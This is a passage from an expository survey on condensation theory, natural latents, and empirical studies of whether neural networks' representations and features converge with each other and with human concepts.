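Two such condensations agree more closely when their latents are well separated, meaning roughly that no two latents contribute to almost the same observables. If both condensations are well separated, each of Alice's latents should correspond to one of Bob's. If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents still nearly determines each of Alice's. Eisenstat wrote that he could prove theorems of this kind, but that his definition had varied from place to place and had no good reference yet. He also called the dice example somewhat artificial and wanted more natural ones.

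Eisenstat also noted that these conditions had no clear connection with the scores. The formula for the excess provides part of that connection. If every group's score is within ε of its lower bound, both parts of the excess are at most ε, so the latents are nearly recoverable and nearly form the hierarchy. The converse fails in the dice example. To answer a question about a single total, the clerk must fetch the biases of two dice, so the score for that total is high however well the biases explain the whole collection. Requiring low scores for every group is therefore much stricter than requiring almost perfect condensation.

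### Natural latents inside a condensation

A perfect condensation of the trees contains a natural latent for each pair, made up of all the latents that contribute to both trees. For the two oaks this is (A, B), and for either oak and the pine it is A. Each natural latent mediates between its two trees, and either tree alone determines it.

For a larger group, the same method collects every latent that contributes to at least two members. If the group's score and those of its subsets are within ε of their lower bounds, the collection has a mediation error of at most ε, and the uncertainty about it given all but one of the observables is also at most ε. The second property is weak redundancy, so the collection is generally more like a minimal latent than a natural one. For the three trees, the collection is (A, B). The collection becomes an approximate natural latent when nearly all the information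 that members of the group share is in the latents that contribute to every member.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose Λ is a natural latent whose mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε. Make Λ the latent for the full set of observables, and make a copy of each observable its own latent. A question about a group G then costs

H(Λ) + Σ H(X_i | Λ), summed over every i in G.

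Mediation means the sum exceeds H(X_G | Λ) by at most ε, and redundancy means H(Λ | X_G) is at most ε, so the total is at most H(X_G) + 2ε. In the exact case, the agreement theorem implies that natural latents are unique, because two natural latents give two perfect condensations whose top latents must determine each other.

Clusters of data show what the extra latents add. Imagine 36 points on a plane in four clusters of nine. The clusters form two pairs, with the centres in each pair fairly close together. All four clusters also have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. A model can generate exactly the same points in several ways:

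- A sequential model generates each point using all the earlier ones. It has a perfect score for the first point and a terrible one for the last, which requires everything that came before.
- A generative neural network turns one long random vector into all 36 points at once. Its score is good only for a question about the whole set, because any smaller question still requires the whole vector.
- A hierarchical model has one latent for the shape, two for the centres of the pairs, four for the centres of the clusters, and one for the remaining details of each point. Its score is fairly good for most groups.

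The hierarchical model isn't perfect, because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre and almost no information about the cluster's shape. When the shape is unknown, a question about one point can take up to 1.6 more bits, but a question about a whole cluster takes hardly any more.

A single natural latent over the 36 points could not cover all of these levels. If it included the centre of each cluster, no single point would be enough to work out the centres of the other three. If it left the centres out, points in the same cluster would still give information about each other. The condensation has separate concepts for the shape, the pairs and the clusters, which is closer to how people have separate words for trees and oaks.

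### The cost of scoring and finding a condensation

The number of groups doubles with each new observable, so 36 points have about 69 billion groups, too many to score one by one. For any group G, the first part of the excess is at most its value for the full set of observables, and the second part is at most the sum of the second parts for G's members. So the excess for G is at most the excess for the full set plus the excesses for G's individual members. The scores for the full set and the 36 individual points are therefore enough to limit all 69 billion, and if those 37 scores are perfect, all the others are too.

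This shortcut makes a proposed condensation easier to check, though each check still requires entropies that may be hard to estimate. The theory defines a good set of latents but gives no procedure for finding one, and there are vastly more ways to distribute information among 69 billion groups than there are groups.

Demski's more basic objection is that the theory measures how much text a clerk fetches but not how hard it is to work out an answer from that text. A notebook in a cipher that would take a century to break gets the same score as one in plain English. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised much the same objection to minimal latents, and the problem also affects the agreement theorem.

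He also finds the rules of the information desk artificial. Visitors must be able to ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. If the clerk could instead look up what to fetch in a master notebook, the manager could write a separate notebook for every combination of questions, and the clerk would fetch exactly one. For the three trees, this would make each answer as short as possible, but the seven notebooks would contain 25 bits in total, compared with 5 for the condensation. None of them would correspond to a concept. Demski suggests counting the bits stored as well as the bits retrieved. The best description would be one compressed file if only storage mattered, and the seven notebooks if only retrieval did. He hopes something like condensation lies in between.

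Another difficulty affects a version of the theory that describes particular strings of digits rather than probability distributions. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit, even if the coin almost always lands heads, so a latent for the coin's bias saves no space when the question is about one flip. Compressing many flips into one block would save space, but answering a question about a single flip would then require the whole block. The probabilistic version avoids this because it can count a predictable flip as a small fraction of a bit.

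In the discussion of Demski's review, one reader doubted that such a theory could help anyone understand the insides of an AI system. The reader complained that mathematical work on alignment generally proves theorems only under questionable assumptions and doesn't help with crucial matters such as how much computation is needed. Demski answered that the agreement theorem is some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under certain conditions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the world meets those conditions, and they fail completely for some simple systems.

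### Data that does not condense

In a perfect condensation, joint entropies add up like areas in a Venn diagram. With three observables, the part common to all three is the latent for the full set, and its size must be

H(Y₁₂₃) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | X₃).

The two oaks share 2 bits, and they still share 1 bit when A is known from the pine, so the latent contains 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Let X₁ and X₂ instead be independent coin flips, and let X₃ record whether they match. The flips share no information until X₃ is known, after which each determines the other. The formula then gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, but no latent can have negative entropy. Demski mentions this quantity, the interaction information, as the reason perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately.

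The three coin variables also show how agreement can fail. One fairly good description treats X₁ and X₂ as basic and computes X₃ from them. It has a perfect score for every group except X₃ alone, which takes 2 bits when 1 would be enough. By symmetry, treating X₁ and X₃ as basic, or X₂ and X₃, would be just as good. Three agents could each use a different one of these descriptions and score equally well, and under the theory they would have no reason to converge.

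Images may be a more important exception. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's rough position and orientation, and others might describe its branches. Eisenstat explains that almost perfect condensation has conflicting requirements here. If an observer has to see every part of the picture before the tree's overall shape is clear, then the patch containing a branch must count as essential evidence about the tree. But the latents for the tree and the branch count as different only if the tree can be recovered without that patch. The conflict disappears when the tree is far larger than the branch, but real scenes contain details of every size in between.

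Another problem is that ten neighbouring points in a picture reveal less about a shape than ten scattered ones. Eisenstat proposes replacing the number of observations with a measure of how well they cover the shape. Even under this broader definition, he expects that many natural distributions, including the colours of points in a visual scene, will have no almost perfect condensation.

Eisenstat recommends two simpler systems as test cases. One is the Ising model near its critical temperature, where large regions of aligned magnets contain smaller islands pointing the other way, which contain still smaller islands. Physicists study it with a series of increasingly coarse variables, which they can choose in more than one way. He would like a theorem that relates the different choices.

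The other is a random walk, with each step left or right decided by a coin flip. The observables are the positions after each of 1,024 steps. Given the position at step 512, the two halves of the walk are independent, so Alice can make this position her top latent, then divide each half in the same way, and so on. Bob makes his first cut at step 500 instead, and his hierarchy is just as valid as hers. Alice's top latent has an entropy of 5.5 bits, and someone who knows Bob's is still 2.8 bits uncertain about it. Bob's latents for shorter stretches of the walk near step 512 supply most of the missing information. Eisenstat therefore expects each latent in one hierarchy to be nearly a function of a few latents in the other, with no pairing between individual concepts, and he leaves open whether a stronger theorem is possible.

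## Do neural networks' representations converge? (2015 to 2026)

Agents that have perfect condensations of the same observables must share their latents, but nobody knows how to read a trained network's latents off its weights. Experimenters instead give two networks the same inputs, or matched inputs such as a picture and its caption, and compare the networks' internal activations, which are easier to observe.

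A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a representation. One network may use 768 numbers where another uses 4,096, and there is no reason to expect the third number in one list to correspond to the third in the other. Researchers therefore compare relationships between inputs, such as whether two photographs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

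### Neighbours and distances

Suppose that two networks each represent six pictures by a single number.

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | Wolf | Cat |
| Wolf | 3 | 5 | Dog | Cat |
| Car | 10 | 50 | Van | Van |
| Van | 11 | 70 | Car | Bus |
| Bus | 13 | 80 | Van | Van |

The cat, the car and the bus each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. If we instead take the two nearest neighbours of each picture, they are always the other two animals or the other two vehicles in both networks, so the overlap is 1. Both networks group the pictures into the same animals and vehicles, but they differ in which animals they place closest together. In general, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k over all inputs i, where N_A(i)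 and N_B(i) are the sets of the k inputs closest to i in each network.

Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. For each network, one subtracts the average representation from every representation and takes the dot product of each pair to get a table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the representations are the same up to rotation and overall scale. When each representation is a single number, CKA is the square of the correlation coefficient, which is 0.96 for the six pictures.

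The two scores can differ. If we move the bus in Network A from 13 to 1,000, every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the network is only 0.35.

### Scores that unrelated networks would get

An experimenter can estimate the score expected by chance by shuffling one network's inputs, so that the dog in one network is compared with, say, the van in the other. With k neighbours and n inputs, the expected neighbour overlap is then k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

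The chance level of CKA is √(d_A d_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which each varies appreciably. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.10 if both networks have an effective dimension of 100, and 0.39 if both have an effective dimension of 400. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so their scores can rise even if they have nothing in common. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favors deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

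Shuffling can't detect similarity that comes from the way the networks are built. Two untrained networks given the same sentences may still represent similar sentences similarly if they process them in similar ways. Measuring this effect requires comparing untrained networks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the representations of 14 language models, first with random weights and then after training. Average CKA fell from 0.864 to 0.612, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Since the untrained models scored higher, a CKA of 0.6 between two trained language models is not by itself evidence that they have discovered the same structure in the world. They may still have learned something in common, because training could replace a similarity that comes from architecture with a smaller one that comes from the data.

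### From matching neurons to the Platonic hypothesis

In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues asked in *Convergent Learning* whether different neural networks learn the same representations, and proposed methods for matching neurons across independently trained networks. The same year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tested whether trained vision networks could exchange layers, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later studies found much shared structure, but also large differences that depended on the training conditions and the measure of similarity.

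In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, treating images and text as different shadows of the same world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to have a good solution in common. And training tends to favour simple solutions. Wentworth has similar reasons for expecting agents to find the same abstractions, though the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns only high-level concepts, while the Platonic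 hypothesis concerns whole representations.

Their best-known experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represented each picture and a language model represented its caption. The score measured how much the picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with the caption's. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) followed the same protocol with language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision models from five, for a total of 204 model pairs. Overlap tended to be higher for language models that were better at predicting text.

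The overlap itself was low. It was 0.135 between DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images alone, and a version of OpenLLaMA with three billion parameters. This means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. That is clear evidence of shared structure between models that had learned from different kinds of data, but the representations were still mostly different, so the claim of convergence depended on the upward trend.

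### Translating without a dictionary

If two representations have the same shape, it should be possible to translate between them without matched examples. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Their method uses one function to translate an embedding from one model's space into another's and a second function to translate it back. It relies on cycle consistency, which means that the result should match the original embedding.

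Cycle consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a translator could send each passage to the wrong place and the reverse translator could undo the mistake. The translated embeddings must also form a cloud of the same shape as the target model's own embeddings. A wrong translation can sometimes meet both requirements. If four equally large clusters sat at the corners of a square, for example, a quarter turn would put every passage in the wrong cluster without changing the overall shape. To know that a translation is correct, researchers have to test it on matched examples not used in training.

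When such a method works, it is stronger evidence than a high overlap, because the shape of each cloud must contain enough information to identify individual passages. But two text models both take text as input, so success with them doesn't show that text and images lead to the same representation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence from alignment between separately trained models comes from restricted settings and doesn't extend to realistic collections of images and text. For example, one blind attempt to match images with words used only standard sets of 100 categories.

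### Does the trend survive correction?

Gröger and colleagues designed a correction for the effects of width and depth. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, and each time recomputed the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below a threshold c, a raw score s becomes

max[(s − c)/(1 − c), 0].

A small model with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45 would get a corrected score of 0.27. A larger one with a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65 would get only 0.14, so the correction can reverse a trend.

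The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near which others, but not on distances or on the overall shape of the representation. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language model size. They traced part of the trend's loss to the search over layers. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest score.

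| Family of language models | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after the correction in all four families. So the correction did not rule out global convergence. But the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend in either direction.

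Neighbour overlap has a different weakness: its trend can depend on how extreme values are treated. The standard analysis limits extreme values in each representation and scales it to a fixed length. When Shi and colleagues only did the scaling, the trend for neighbour overlap in the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed from 0.84 to −0.92. A conclusion about whether minds converge on the structure of reality shouldn't depend on this choice, and nobody has yet given a principled reason to prefer one treatment.

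### Coarse and fine agreement

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring exact distances, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference matters. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It linked all the inputs in each representation into a single network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than would be expected by chance, and the number generally rose with capability.

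However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links still overlapped more than chance in nearly every pair of models, but their overlap showed no clear trend with size. Comparing trees is therefore largely another way to measure local agreement.

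You and colleagues also required the two models to agree on the length of each shared link. Under a moderate requirement, where a 10% mismatch in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the average score for neighbours fell to 39% of its original value. Under a requirement ten times stricter, it fell to 6%, but at that level even a 1% mismatch removes nearly two-thirds of a link's weight, and few measurements of any kind would agree that closely. The trend with capability also weakened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative than the drop in scores.

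Agreement on nearest neighbours can still be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be another car just because nothing closer is available. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues tested this with larger collections. With 15 million pictures and captions, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single nearest neighbour. The overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection.

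Any fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region as the collection grows, so the fall means that the original experiment had tested little besides broad categories, not that the models agree on those categories less than people had thought. Koepke and colleagues also found that stronger language models and richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement, and that the upward trend levelled off for recent language models. Most of the other tests use language models from about 2023.

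These results are stronger evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than against natural abstractions, because a theory of concepts such as "car" does not require two minds to agree on which two cars are most alike. However, training on data that people have selected, labelled and described could also explain why models agree about broad categories.

### Where in the network the models agree

Usama and Chang compared models at different stages of solving a problem. They used 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Fourteen of the models, with up to 14 billion parameters, formed the main group.

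Overall, the 14 models were more alike on questions that most of them answered incorrectly than on questions that most answered correctly. The average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models answered correctly and 0.830 on those that at least ten did. The two largest models showed a similar difference. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks become alike by representing the world correctly. In mathematics, however, the models were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic and many ways to reason about science or common sense, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

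They then divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

In a further experiment, Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's representations to predict whether another model would be right. Its accuracy was 66%, while always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9%. Removing the directions that the classifier used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger sample, so Usama and Chang concluded that the models share this information but hardly use it. The result is hard to interpret because the classifier had found very little information to remove and could detect only linearly encoded information.

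Their results still show why a single score isn't enough to tell whether two networks have the same concepts. The average depends on which layers and questions are chosen, and the highest scores may come from parts of the networks that have not yet processed the input much.

### Shared data, architecture and objectives

Two networks can form similar representations because the world has a structure that any good learner would find, or because they learned under similar constraints. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) defend the second explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that a creature can sense and act on, and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. Similarly, the constraints on a neural network include its architecture, training data and objective. On this view, systems share representations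 to the extent that their constraints overlap, and no single representation is best for all of them.

Both hypotheses allow for partial agreement between systems, but they predict different kinds of disagreement. If all good learners are approaching one representation, the differences should be errors that shrink with capability. If representations are adapted to different constraints, the differences should be systematic and some should remain. For example, a network that distinguishes dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different features, and neither has a worse model of the world. This resembles Soto's argument that abstractions depend on the observer.

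Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch, echolocation and whiskers can all detect a solid object in the way. The disagreement is therefore about how many concepts are universal, which existing experiments can't yet show. Bosch and colleagues review evidence that differences between representations are systematic, but they offer no measure of constraints that would predict how similar two new systems should be.

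Shared data is the most obvious source of agreement. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work in which Zeyu Li and colleagues identify overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations. Some of the vision models in the Platonic experiments had learned from captions or labels that people chose. DINOv2 had not, so its overlap with language models is better evidence of convergence. But that overlap could still partly reflect people's choices about what to photograph and which details to mention in the captions.

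Comparing how quickly agreement disappears as the test becomes finer shows how much that agreement depends on the models having something in common. Shi and colleagues made the test finer by increasing the number of images and captions from 256 to 16,384 while keeping the number of neighbours at ten. The last column gives the proportion of the overlap that remains, calculated from the typical rates of decline they found.

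| Pairs of models | What they have in common | Overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Pythia with different random seeds | Architecture, data and objective | 96% |
| Different vision models | Kind of input | 42% |
| Vision and language models | Matched pictures and captions only | 9% |
| Unrelated models | Nothing | 2% |

Almost all fine-grained agreement remains when only the random seed differs, but most of it disappears when the kind of input differs, as Bosch and colleagues would predict. The comparison can't separate the effects of architecture, data and objective because it changes several of them at once.

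The untrained baseline shows that shared architecture matters when both models receive the same text. Shared architecture explains the agreement between pictures and captions less convincingly, because a network with random weights has no obvious way to connect the pixels of a car with the word "car". Repeating the picture-caption experiment with untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from simple features such as colour.

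Shi and colleagues studied the effect of objectives in a model small enough for proofs. Two learners see pairs of related inputs and must give related inputs similar representations, but they measure success with different formulas. With enough data, both learners put all the distances between inputs in the same order, but they disagree about the distances themselves however much data they see. In simulations of 96 pairs of learners, no pair agreed exactly on the order of the distances between eight test inputs after 270 million examples, but 94 pairs did after 17 billion.

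That would explain why real networks agree more about neighbours than about distances. But if it were the main reason, a single curve should convert distances in a vision model into distances in a language model. In a typical pair of models, the best such curve accounted for about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less, beyond what a straight line could explain. Real vision and language models therefore differ in the relationships they represent, not just in the scale on which they represent them.

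### Why training might choose matching representations

A network's task usually doesn't determine its representations, which is a version of Quine's problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is six times the input. The weights (1, 6), (2, 3) and (√6, √6) all give the correct output. With more numbers in the middle layer, a network can stretch one direction tenfold and shrink it again in the next layer. This can change which inputs have neighbouring representations without changing the network's output.

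Ziyin and Chuang, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that training can lead networks to matching representations even when most of the weights that minimise the training error do not give them. They study deep linear networks placed between two fixed transformations. Each layer of these networks only multiplies its input by a matrix. If two such networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds even when the networks have different widths and depths and learn from different data.

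Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, so each step is partly random. In the case with two weights, an error of r on an input x produces a step whose squared size is proportional to r²x²(w₁² + w₂²). The sum w₁² + w₂² is 37 for the weights (1, 6), 13 for (2, 3), and 12 for (√6, √6), so the steps are smallest when the weights are balanced. Random steps tend to move the weights from places where the noise is large to places where it is small. Ziyin and Chuang call this tendency an "entropic force", and in their networks it leads to the matching solution.

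The proof suggests at least six ways for the match to fail. For example, it fails when the networks learn from unrelated data, or when each training step uses all the examples and so has no random error. The second case matters because it means the world does not determine the representation even in this simple setting. The match also depends on random error in the learning algorithm, which a mind that learned differently might not have.

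Shi and colleagues reached a compatible result for linear networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. When training was nearly noiseless, differences in the starting weights persisted, and none of 48 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours or distances at any sample size tested. A small amount of weight decay, which penalises large weights, made agreement reliable from about 4,000 examples onwards. Noise and weight decay are therefore alternative ways to remove the differences left by the starting weights.

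It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary, nonlinear networks. Shi and colleagues predicted that image classifiers trained without weight decay would not reliably agree on neighbours, but all 96 pairs did when trained on 250,000 images.

### Minimal machines that tolerate small errors

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) instead asks what two networks must share if each contains a model of the same environment. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces outputs probabilistically. Its visible behaviour is the probability of each output sequence given each action sequence.

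Suppose a machine outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while someone presses "continue", and pauses when they press "stay". It needs only two states, one for each place in the pattern. A four-state machine can behave identically by cycling through two copies of the pattern. Merging its matching states produces the two-state machine, so anyone who finds the four-state machine inside a network can recover the two-state one.

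For transducers in general, there may be no single smallest machine to which all the others reduce. One does exist if the current state, action and output always determine the next state, and its states are then essentially the causal states of computational mechanics. Cifuentes calls a machine a linear transducer if its states are vectors and its internal probabilities may be negative. Among linear transducers, there is also a unique minimal machine, up to a change of coordinates.

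These earlier results required identical behaviour, but two networks trained on slightly different data will never behave identically. Cifuentes proves that the minimal linear transducer is stable. If another machine's behaviour differs from the original's by a small enough ε, its minimal linear transducer maps onto the original's with an error of at most a constant times ε. He proves a similar result, under a further condition, for machines whose next state is always determined. Stability fails for unrestricted transducers, where even simple behaviours have implementations with no approximate mapping between them.

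This addresses a weakness of the translation theorem, which assumes that two agents have the same probabilities. It is consistent with the million-bit channel example, where Alice's and Bob's predictions differ too much to count as close in Cifuentes's sense.

The constant depends on the environment, and the result holds only when the errors are small enough. If two hidden states produce a 1 with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an error of 0.01 in each can make them indistinguishable, and a minimal machine would then merge them. The theorem also compares minimal machines, whereas a large network can contain a lot of redundant machinery. Experiments have found structures like predictive states inside some neural networks. Cifuentes knew of none that had looked for linear transducers, and he suggests doing that next.

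### Similar representations and natural latents

Similarity scores compare one representation with another, while mediation and redundancy concern how a latent relates to the observables, so representations can score high and still fail either condition. Two networks that copied every pixel would have a CKA of 1. Their representations would trivially mediate between the left and right halves of a picture, but neither half alone would be enough to recover them. Two networks that kept only the colour of the top left pixel would also have a CKA of 1, but that colour would hardly ever mediate between the halves.

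The score can also be low when one representation can be translated exactly into the other. Suppose Alice represents each input by one number, while Bob uses that number and 99 others, all independent and equally variable. Bob's representation determines Alice's exactly, yet the CKA between them is only 0.1. The translation theorem guarantees this kind of one-way relationship when Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator. To look for it, an experimenter should try to predict each network's variables from the other's, testing the two directions separately.

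The experiments with pictures and captions come closest to testing redundancy. If a picture and its caption are the two observables, the broad category on which the two models agree is information that can be found in either. But an overlap in neighbours shows only that the two sources are correlated. It doesn't show that each one determines the category, or how much uncertainty about the category remains given either one.

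None of these scores measures mediation. Once the category is known, a picture and its caption still share many details, such as the colour of the car or the number of people beside it, so the category alone is probably a poor mediator. A direct test would have to estimate how much information the observables still share given the network's representation, as Chan, Lang and Jenner's proposed experiment on handwritten digits would do.

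## Do models and people share concepts? (2020 to 2026)

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about individual concepts such as "tree", but similarity scores compare whole representations. Two networks could both have the concept of a tree and still get a low score because the rest of their representations differ. A more direct test is to find individual concepts inside one network, then look for the same ones in other networks and in people.

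### Finding a feature

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a picture contains a curve or a text is in French. Features are hard to identify from single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different direction in the space of activations for each feature, with some overlap between the directions.

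Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−1, 1.74) is twice the second direction. Its dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves (0, 2, 0). The second feature is therefore present with strength 2, although neither neuron represents it on its own.

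A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from data. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard equations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then uses f to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising the total strength of the features, so only a few are active for any input. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A newer version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features. To find out what a feature means, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most.

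### Matching features across language models

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation) form in different neural networks. They called this claim universality and described it as speculative. One of their examples was neurons that detect curves, which appear in several image networks.

The obvious way to test whether two language models share concepts is to train a sparse autoencoder on each, run both on the same text, and pair the features whose strengths rise and fall together. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues review this method in *SharedSAE* (2026) and report that it pairs only a minority of features. The method also requires both models to split text into the same pieces, or tokens.

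Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even from a single model, so a low match between models does not show that they have different concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

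Ognev and colleagues avoid matching by training one list of features for four language models at once. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

1. Give all four models the same text, and find the points where their tokens line up.
2. At each point, use a separate encoder for each model to turn its activation into strengths for the features on the common list.
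3. Select 128 features for all four models. Half the time the models select them jointly, and half the time one randomly chosen model selects them alone.
4. Train each model's decoder to rebuild that model's activation from its own feature strengths, and also from those of every other model.

| Measure | Average over the models |
|---|---|
| Variance explained by a separate autoencoder for each model | 83.1% |
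| Variance explained by the common features, with the model selecting alone | 80.3% |
| Variance explained by feature strengths taken from another model | 74.9% |
| Features that all four models select for the same piece of text | 59 of 128 |

The third measure is close to the test that similarity scores leave out, which is to predict one network's variables from another's in each direction. For all twelve combinations of source and target, the result was between 73% and 79%. (These figures assume that the experimenter knows the overall size of the target model's activation.)

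Training forced some of this agreement, so attaching a new model afterwards is a better test. Ognev and colleagues trained the list on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The features selected using the first three models then explained 94% to 96% as much of the new model's variance as an autoencoder trained for it alone. The result was almost as good for a model with a partly different architecture. But the new decoder could give each feature any direction, and the new encoder set the features' strengths. The experiment therefore shows that one list of distinctions can organise all these models' activations, but not that each model would have produced that list on its own.

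Features with a clear meaning in one model kept it fairly well in the others. An automatic procedure wrote a description of each feature and gave it a clarity score from 0 to 1, roughly how reliably text that fits the description activates the feature. Only 17% of the features had a description that scored at least 0.9 in at least one model, and those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four. Features from separate autoencoders were similarly hard to describe clearly, so sharing the list of features did not cause the low scores.

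The models' features were less similar in what they do. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature on how it relates to the model's input and how it affects the output, and these scores had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 across pairs of models. Two models can thus respond to the same thing but use that information differently. All four models are small and were trained largely on human-written text, so shared data could explain much of what they have in common.

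### Which object is the odd one out?

Psychologists infer people's concepts from their choices, since they can't train a sparse autoencoder on a person's thoughts. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object changes which similarities matter. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

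The usual analysis gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of a few dozen dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that someone pairs them is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all three possible pairs. Suppose tomato, milk and wine each have a weight of 1 on "food", milk and wine also have a weight of 1 on "drink", and a table has no weight on either. If the three objects are tomato, milk and the table, the similarity of tomato and milk is 1 and the other two similarities are 0, so the probability that someone pairs tomato with milk is 58%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have 1, so the probability that someone pairs milk with wine is 58%.

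The largest collection of such choices covers 1,854 objects. It contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The judgements cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the dimensions have to predict the rest.

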